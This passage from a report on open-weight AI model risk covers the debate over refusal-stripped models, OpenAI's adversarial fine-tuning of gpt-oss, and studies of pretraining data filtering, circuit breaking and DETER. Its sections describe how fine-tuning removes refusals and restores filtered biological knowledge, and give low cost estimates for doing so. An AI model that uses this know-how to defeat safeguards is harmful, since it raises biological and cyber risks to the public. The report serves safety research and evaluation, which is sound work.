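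- **Repair.** More people looking for weaknesses means that more weaknesses get found and fixed, as has happened with open-source software.

The letter also says that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that protections should respond to demonstrated harms.

On safeguards, the signatories concede that "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They accept the central fact behind the fragility argument, at least for open weights, but argue that the benefits justify the risk.

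The comparison with open-source software is weakest on repair. When someone fixes a security flaw in a web browser, most users install the update because the flaw put them at risk. A person who wants a model to help with a crime has no reason to install a version that refuses more often. Public scrutiny can therefore do little about a weakness that a user wants to keep, though it can still help developers fix flaws that hurt users and build better models in future.

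Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days after the letter appeared. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His main example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while preparing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Hadley, who also supports open models, proposes that developers try to remove the refusals from their own models before releasing them, and publish the results.

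Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while the letter's signatories include companies that host open models or sell the chips to run them.

People can defend open weights without defending stripped models, although some defend both. Weidmann told NPR that his tool has good and bad uses like any other, and that a handful of companies should not decide what AI may say. Stripped models have legitimate uses, such as helping security researchers simulate attacks and helping police explore how terrorists might plan an attack.

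### How much harm has followed

Nobody seriously disputes that refusals can be removed with little effort. UK AISI said so in 2025, before the current tool existed, and Google told the Financial Times that the technique was a known challenge for all open models. There is much less evidence about what people have done with models whose refusals have been removed.

WXXI News calls the evidence of misuse anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Several people on X said they had made pornography with models whose refusals had been removed. These accounts suggest that people with bad intentions are interested in such models, but none describes a completed attack.

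10a Labs looked at software instead. It found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 of them (25%) as malicious by design and the rest as ambiguous. These projects may have few users or none. The number of new projects also began to climb in mid-2025, before the tool came out, when stripped models were becoming easier to install. This suggests that convenience matters more to people building such software than the number of models available.

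Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help, and these are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers AI tools in general, so it does not show how many cases involved a model with its refusals removed. It also does not show that the attackers would have failed without AI.

His organisation compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Only two of the 27 had had their refusals removed, so most of the 15 still had their safety training in place.

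Results for ordinary crime are less worrying. UK AISI ran 20,000 evaluations based on multi-step crimes on 14 text models and found that the models gave little practical help with fraud, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). AISI still judged uncensored open models riskier than closed ones. On terrorism, CSIS expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, and quotes the criticism that claims in this area often rest on worst cases instead of demonstrated use.

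Hadley agrees that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, simple and adaptable technology, but thinks this makes stripped models more attractive to them. He also warns that arrests and prosecutions lag behind events by months or years, and a model running on a private computer leaves the developer no record of what someone asked it. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that small-scale misuse is rare, though it is better evidence about mass-casualty attacks, which would be harder to miss. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, still treats the first such attack as a future event.

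## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how many unsafe requests their models refused, but OpenAI knew that users could train the models to stop refusing.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI attacked its own model by training private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

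According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

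### How OpenAI played the attacker

The study assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI used the system it uses to train its reasoning models, so it probably had better tools than most real attackers.

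The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. For the biology version, they added specialist material and practice with a web browser. For the cybersecurity version, they added capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous biological content out of the pretraining data and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see what difference this made, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After the same training to stop them refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology.

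Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. But the filtering left half the text in those datasets, and a model may not need all the text on a subject to learn it. The result is therefore better evidence about reducing the text on a subject than about removing it.

### What the extra training achieved

The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The biology version beat the expert baseline.

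The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests. The open models are DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

| Test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Better | Worse | About equal to all three |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Worse | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
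| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80% baseline for practical knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, and every model beat the 63% benchmark for a strong individual expert. On published protocols, however, every model scored below even the median expert's 42%.

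OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model generally weaker than o3 should be below it too. The gap was less clear in tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. In those tests, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. The version trained for cybersecurity came within 3 percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges, but its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone trying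 to break into a live system unnoticed.

The original gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so its safety training was not suppressing any capability there that an attacker could bring out. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

### Two arguments for releasing the weights

The study supports replying to the fragility argument by assuming that someone will remove the model's refusals, then assessing how much harm the model could do without them. This reply has two versions.

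Let W(M) be the dangerous capability of the worst version of model M that an attacker could realistically make.

**The absolute-threshold argument** holds that a release is acceptable if

W(M) < T,

where T is the level at which a model becomes seriously dangerous. If the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon even after an expert attack, it does not much matter that its refusals are weak.

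**The marginal-risk argument** holds that a release is acceptable if

W(M) − W(N) ≤ ε,

where N is the most dangerous open model already available and ε is some small amount. An attacker who can already download N gains little from M, so withholding M would not achieve much.

A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. The first open model with any useful knowledge of virology might be far below T, and so pass the absolute test, but fail the marginal test because it adds a lot to what was public. A very dangerous model could pass the marginal test because another company had released an equally dangerous one the week before.

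The marginal test also allows danger to build up over successive releases. Suppose the danger threshold T is 60, the permitted increase ε is 3, and the best open model scores 50. Four developers in turn release models scoring 53, 56, 59 and 62. Each model adds 3 points to the previous best, so each passes, but the last is above the danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

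OpenAI relied on both arguments, concluding that gpt-oss was below High and that on most biology tests some existing open model already scored at or near the same level.

### How much the test can prove

The absolute argument depends on how hard the developer tried. OpenAI tried harder than most attackers could, but Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attempt may have fallen short. Their specialist datasets were fairly small, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not pretrain the model further on the documents that had been filtered out, which might have helped because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The similar biology scores of gpt-oss and o4-mini suggest that an attacker would not gain much this way, but nobody tested it directly.

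An attacker might also get help from someone with more resources. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It points out that the study did not cover the possibility that a biology startup would retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the new weights, which could give attackers a better starting point even if the startup meant no harm.

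METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. This outside scrutiny was useful but narrow, because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders don't know T, so they can't check whether W(M) is below it.

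The missing criteria matter more because the biology result was not a comfortable pass. METR says o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except the test on published protocols. The result therefore depended heavily on one kind of task. A reviewer suggested dropping that test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, reasoning that it gave a unique safety signal, and added the test on unpublished protocols.

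The marginal argument has a different weakness, which is that its baseline keeps changing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and their strong results made the release look less significant, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

The comparison was also uneven. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a web browser but gave the other open models neither, so it probably underestimated W(N) and overstated what gpt-oss added. That makes its conclusion safer, but test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, so an attacker might prefer it to a much bigger model with the same scores.

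Both arguments rest on a one-time judgement about a permanent release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against the techniques it had in 2025, but an attacker can use whatever techniques exist in 2030. A mistake would also affect later decisions, because a public model becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

### The shrinking lag behind closed models

The absolute argument was easier to make in 2025 because open models were further from the threshold, though the margin was not large even then. Shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had started treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

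The best recent measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones cover cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models with closed models of similar ability and counts the months between their releases. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

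AISI probably underestimated the open models' capabilities slightly, because it did not try specific ways of improving their performance. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. The results do not cover biology, and AISI warns against assuming that the lag will stay the same.

That uncertainty matters because in April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in closed models' cyber capability since it began testing. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match those closed models between August and November 2026. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

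In July 2026, Kimi K3 brought open models closer to the most capable US models. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this does not prove that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

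Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of Irregular's benchmarks of long cyber operations. Closed models began solving some of the tasks in early 2026, and K3 now solves some too, although the best closed models remain more reliable on the hardest tasks.

K3's results would be hard to defend solely by arguing that they add little to what open models can already do, at least in cybersecurity, because K3 clearly outperformed the previous best open model. They also raised the baseline for other developers. A developer whose model reaches step 17 could say in August that it added nothing new, even though the same model could have counted as a significant advance in June.

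### Whether other developers repeated the test

It is unclear whether any developer repeated OpenAI's experiment for a major release in 2026. The joint government assessment of K3 describes no attempt to train the model to be more dangerous. K3 attempted the attacks with its existing safeguards in place, so evaluators hardly needed to remove the safeguards to see a risk, but further training might have raised its scores. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model's weights.

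Meta took a lighter approach with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it released in August 2026. The model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, rates its risk as "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, where Meta tested it, and in cybersecurity, where Meta inferred the rating from its assessment of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.0. The card describes safety training but no adversarial fine-tuning, though it refers readers to a longer report for the methods.

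Meta's case for Glimmer rested partly on a comparison with models that were already open. It found Glimmer less capable than larger open models, including K3, and concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. Glimmer scored 37.0% on a virology test and K3 scored 48.0%, but their scores on a test of laboratory protocols were much closer, at 80.2% and 81.9%. Comparing scores also leaves out a difference in access, since Glimmer can run on a consumer graphics card and K3 is far too large for one.

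On October 15, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as a model for coding and long tasks. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said that the model had passed its release criteria. Mint does not report whether Meta tested a version without the safety training. OpenAI's study suggests that the release decision should depend on tests of that version.

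This model may also be easier for outsiders to train than gpt-oss would have been for the attacker OpenAI imagined. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day of the release. These tools will be useful to ordinary developers, but they also leave an attacker with less to build.

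## Training a model without biological-threat knowledge

OpenAI measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become after an attacker had trained away its refusals. A developer could try to limit that danger before release by making sure the model never learns the dangerous material. OpenAI saw no easy gain from halving some of its biology data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues at the research nonprofit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tried a much more thorough version. They removed nearly all material related to biological threats from the training text, trained language models from scratch on what remained, and then tried to teach the models the removed material.

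### How the filter works

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half other material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and example questions with answers.

The full filter has two stages:

1. Search every document for terms on a keyword list. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the corpus.
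2. Pass the other documents to a classifier, which scores how likely each one is to contain material related to biological threats. Remove those that score above a threshold.

The keyword search is very cheap and clears 91.58% of the web documents, so the slower classifier only has to read the remaining 8.42%.

To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers that experts had selected as closely related to biological threats. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. They trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. These included papers rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, so the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific journals.

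The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the keyword list catches, which is 8.42% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. The weak filter treats the first 500 billion tokens the same way, but uses the classifier to keep some of the documents the keyword list catches in the final mixture, which reduces the share removed there to 4.96%.

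Both versions remove a lot of harmless text. The keyword list includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a birth defect, so a page about babies' health could easily be removed. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The researchers also set the classifier's threshold cautiously, at about 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages would have removed only 0.94% of the web documents.

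Building the full two-stage filter and running it on all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model (2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²²). Using the keyword list alone takes even less. The bigger practical drawback is that developers have to filter the data before training, so the method cannot repair an existing model.

### What WMDP-Bio measures

The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test. It has 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and the history of bioterrorism. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge related to dangerous knowledge without including the dangerous knowledge itself, so that researchers could share them. One question is which of four viral vectors (viruses used to carry genes into cells) works well in both dividing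 and non-dividing cells, which someone developing a gene therapy would also need to know.

The test relies on the assumption that a model that lacks this neighbouring knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. That is plausible, because the same papers and textbooks tend to cover both. A high score is harder to interpret, because making a weapon takes more than knowing facts.

The original questions are also too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models given only the four answer options scored between 50% and 55%. A filtered model could therefore score well above chance without any biological knowledge.

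O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. One drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without being shown the question, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four answers together, so it cannot choose one by comparing it with the others. Instead, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer scores highest.

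### What the filtered models lost

| Model | Shortcut questions dropped | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average score fell by about half a point with the strong filter and rose by nearly two points with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues still warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

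The loss of biological knowledge is clear but incomplete. Both filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. With the options visible, the strong-filter model scored about 10 points above chance, compared with 18 points for the unfiltered model. Some of that 10-point margin may come from knowledge that got past the filter, and some may come from skill at choosing between options.

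The filtered models might also have done worse only because the filter removed multiple-choice practice material. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice examples about other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

### Teaching the material back

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing safeguards for this purpose. It trains a finished model so that its internal activations on harmful text become unrelated to the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay the same.

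Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them slightly more when the answer options were hidden. Neither method was consistently better against jailbreaks.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats, going through the set twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. This was a longer attack than any they could find in earlier work on models of at least a billion weights. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after pretraining.

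This was a demanding test because the fine-tuning papers included some that experts had used to write the WMDP questions. The attack therefore trained the models on some of the answers, but they still did not catch up.

A second experiment used the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally undo circuit breaking. An attacker could also undo it without finding any dangerous text. The Wikipedia text could restore the circuit-broken model's knowledge because that knowledge was still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had much less to restore.

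The filtered models did worse in one other test, where the researchers interfered directly with their internal activity and scores on the multiple-choice questions rose surprisingly far. The interference did not raise scores when the options were hidden, so the researchers suspect that it mostly made the models better at multiple choice. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave better protection against this attack and some jailbreaks.

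### Text supplied in the conversation

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model could use information it had never learned if a user supplied it. They used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

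Circuit breaking was more useful here. Models trained with it failed to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer, because the training had disrupted how they processed such text. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' broader view that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where users reach the model through interfaces its developer monitors.

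How serious this problem is depends on how much the model helps someone who already has the right paper. The researchers played the problem down in a footnote, reasoning that a person who can search for dangerous information could read it without a model. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In an autumn 2026 post, he wrote that he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in mid-2025 (O'Brien, 2026). He can write code himself, he wrote, but still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. In the same way, a model might help someone apply a virology paper that they could already read.

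The experiment cannot settle this, because finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than using a paper to plan laboratory work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has directly tested whether large models search less effectively when they lack knowledge of the subject. The paper suggests they might, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field. If so, filtering would still reduce the danger from a model with a search tool, though by an unknown amount.

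The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A developer could train the model without the dangerous material and give it access to a restricted database when a trusted user is using it. This would serve the same purpose as Rathi and Radford's pair of models but require training only one.

### Whether data would hold an attacker back

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens are not very much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50 in rented computing, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The original experiment did not fully restore the lost scores, so the true figure may be higher, but even ten such runs would cost only about $500.

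The case for filtering therefore rests on the shortage of good fine-tuning text described earlier, which O'Brien and colleagues think could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars to overcome. This obstacle would be greatest for people without expertise, who would also gain most from a dangerous model. Developers can help by not publishing the documents they filter out, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution.

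There are several reasons to doubt that the data would be such an obstacle:

- The $200,000 that it cost to make the WMDP datasets and tests is a loose guide, because it also covered chemistry and hacking and the writing of the questions.
- The papers used for fine-tuning had already been published, so the attack did not depend on secret material.
- Only one capable group has to assemble the data and publish the retrained weights, much as METR feared a biology startup might do with gpt-oss.

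Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins instead of from text. Researchers use them to predict what a mutation will do, and someone could misuse them to help design a pathogen.

Filtering worked well at first, especially in larger models. The largest unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations much better than the smallest ones. The filtered models made only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins, but 99% on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences. Even in the most expensive case, recovering the lost performance cost only $47 to $79 of computing. An earlier study of similar models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation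 Models* (2025), also found that attackers may be able to recover capabilities that developers had tried to filter out.

These results show that filtering gives little protection once the attacker has the missing data. They involve protein sequences rather than laboratory protocols, so they do not show that dangerous text would be as easy to collect. For a text model, the strength of the safeguard depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to find good text, and nobody has measured that for real threats.

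### How far the results carry over

The models in the original study were weak even by the standards of 2025. They handled only text and were not trained as chatbots, and their training ended soon after the unfiltered version passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. On the questions without shortcuts, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 65%. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that better attacks probably exist.

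One reader of O'Brien's summary raised the objection, mentioned earlier, that a more capable model might reconstruct dangerous facts from harmless knowledge. The 6.9-billion-weight models are too weak to test this properly. The protein results suggest that larger models may lose more capability from filtering, but the protein models predict sequences and do not infer missing facts by reasoning.

The researchers have described their findings with very different degrees of confidence. In the University of Oxford's 2025 announcement, Stephen Casper, who led the work with O'Brien, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This was an overstatement, since their own fine-tuning had raised the model's scores. O'Brien now worries that the paper painted a "too rosy picture" and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution.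 He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve. In his view, a robust safeguard would stop an open model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when a user supplies it, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

### Making a model harder to teach

O'Brien and colleagues had also added false biology to the training data, to make the filtered models misinformed rather than just ignorant. This mostly failed, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with biological language. Glarou and Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, had more success with a different approach in *DETER* (November 2026).

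Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Most developers would throw these away, but Glarou and Jaggi used the most medical quarter of them as material to train against. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

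ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη · ∇L(medical text)

Here θ is the model's weights, L measures how badly the model predicts the text, and ∇L is the direction of change that would increase L fastest. The learning rate is η, and c makes the suppression steps larger, usually by a factor of 5. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the model's predictions worse instead of better. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

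Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. It includes RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, for comparison.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
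|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage grew with model size, and general ability fell slightly. Performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more. The trend is promising but uncertain, because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a gentler setting (c = 3) for the largest.

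In absolute terms, this is still very little protection. The largest model reached the target after roughly 51 fine-tuning steps on 2.09 million tokens, equal to about 0.01% of its pretraining data. With filtering alone, two or three steps were enough.

Those figures can't be compared directly with the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical prose well, which partly means picking up its vocabulary and style. Answering questions takes specific facts. When their filtered model with 521 million weights reached the target, it was no better at medical questions than before the fine-tuning, so the 20-fold figure does not show how much harder it is to restore useful medical knowledge. In a longer attack, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than models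 with ordinary filtering. By the end, the suppressed models were level with models trained by Rathi and Radford's method, which removes individual medical words instead of whole documents.

### Where suppression ends and removal begins

DETER is hard to classify as suppression or removal. Glarou and Jaggi call it suppression, but most of the medical knowledge it targets was never in the model, because the filter had removed about 99% of the medical documents. DETER also does better than removal on the usual measure, which is how much training it takes to regain a capability. If removal means that regaining a capability takes about as much training as learning it anew, a model that has only been filtered should be the baseline, and the DETER model needed 20 times as much training as the filtered model.

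How hard it is to regain a capability depends on how much knowledge is still in the weights and how easily the model learns, which can vary separately. Filtering reduces the remaining knowledge but doesn't seem to affect how easily the model learns. DETER appears to reduce both, though Glarou and Jaggi have not yet examined what changed inside the model.

A score taken before any attack measures neither. After RMU, the largest model did even worse on medical questions than the DETER model, but it needed only 0.15 million tokens to reach the target.

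For someone releasing open weights, the total cost to an attacker of obtaining the harmful capability matters more than whether a safeguard counts as suppression or removal. If an attacker already has the right text and can train the model on it for $100, a model that lacks the knowledge is not much safer than one in which the knowledge is suppressed.

The distinction matters more when nobody trains the model on the missing text, as when a company adapts it for ordinary work. The Wikipedia experiment tested this case, and the harmless training undid circuit breaking but not the effects of filtering. Glarou and Jaggi attacked their models only with medical text. Applying the same harmless fine-tuning to a DETER model would help show how much of its resistance comes from suppressing medical knowledge that slipped past the filter.

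## Removing toxic text from training data

O'Brien and colleagues removed facts about biological threats from their models with little other damage. Developers have filtered toxic text (text that is insulting, threatening, profane or sexually explicit) from training data since at least 2019, and the results are the best evidence for the inevitability argument. Models trained on less toxic text produce less of it, but they are also worse at recognising it, and some experiments suggest that they are harder to correct afterwards.

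### A small loss of recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different selections of text. To filter out toxic text, they used Perspective, an automated tool that scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and dropped every document above a chosen score.

To measure toxic output, they then gave the models prompts likely to draw out abuse and used Perspective to score the replies. To measure recognition of toxic text, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new ones. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

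| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Drop pages scoring above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Drop pages scoring above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Drop pages scoring above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output and reduced recognition by about 5%. On the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books and code, the same filter cut toxic output by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%.

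Most of the drop on C4 came from two tests of adversarial hate speech, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two tests fell by less than 2 points. The smaller effects in the table may be noise, since Longpre and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their experiments, and their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test.

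The filtered models were also trained on less text, but that probably doesn't explain why they were worse at recognition. Recognition improved by 1.8% when a filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4.

These results support a weak version of premise 2, that training on toxic text helps a model recognise it. They don't show that a model needs much toxic text for this, because even the most heavily filtered model could learn to recognise most of it from labelled examples. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers keep the toxic text and deal with toxic output after pretraining, much as Wu had proposed for racist documents in 2021.

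### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that advice by adding posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, to the training text of models with 1 billion weights. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models at each step.

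As the share of toxic text in the training data rose to 20%, the models wrote more toxic text. After the researchers applied a correction, the models trained on more toxic text wrote less of it than the others. The main correction was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity as it writes. The researchers also tried instructing the models to be respectful and training them further on pairs of better and worse replies.

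The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which did best after steering. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. The last two columns show how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, clean | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
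| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
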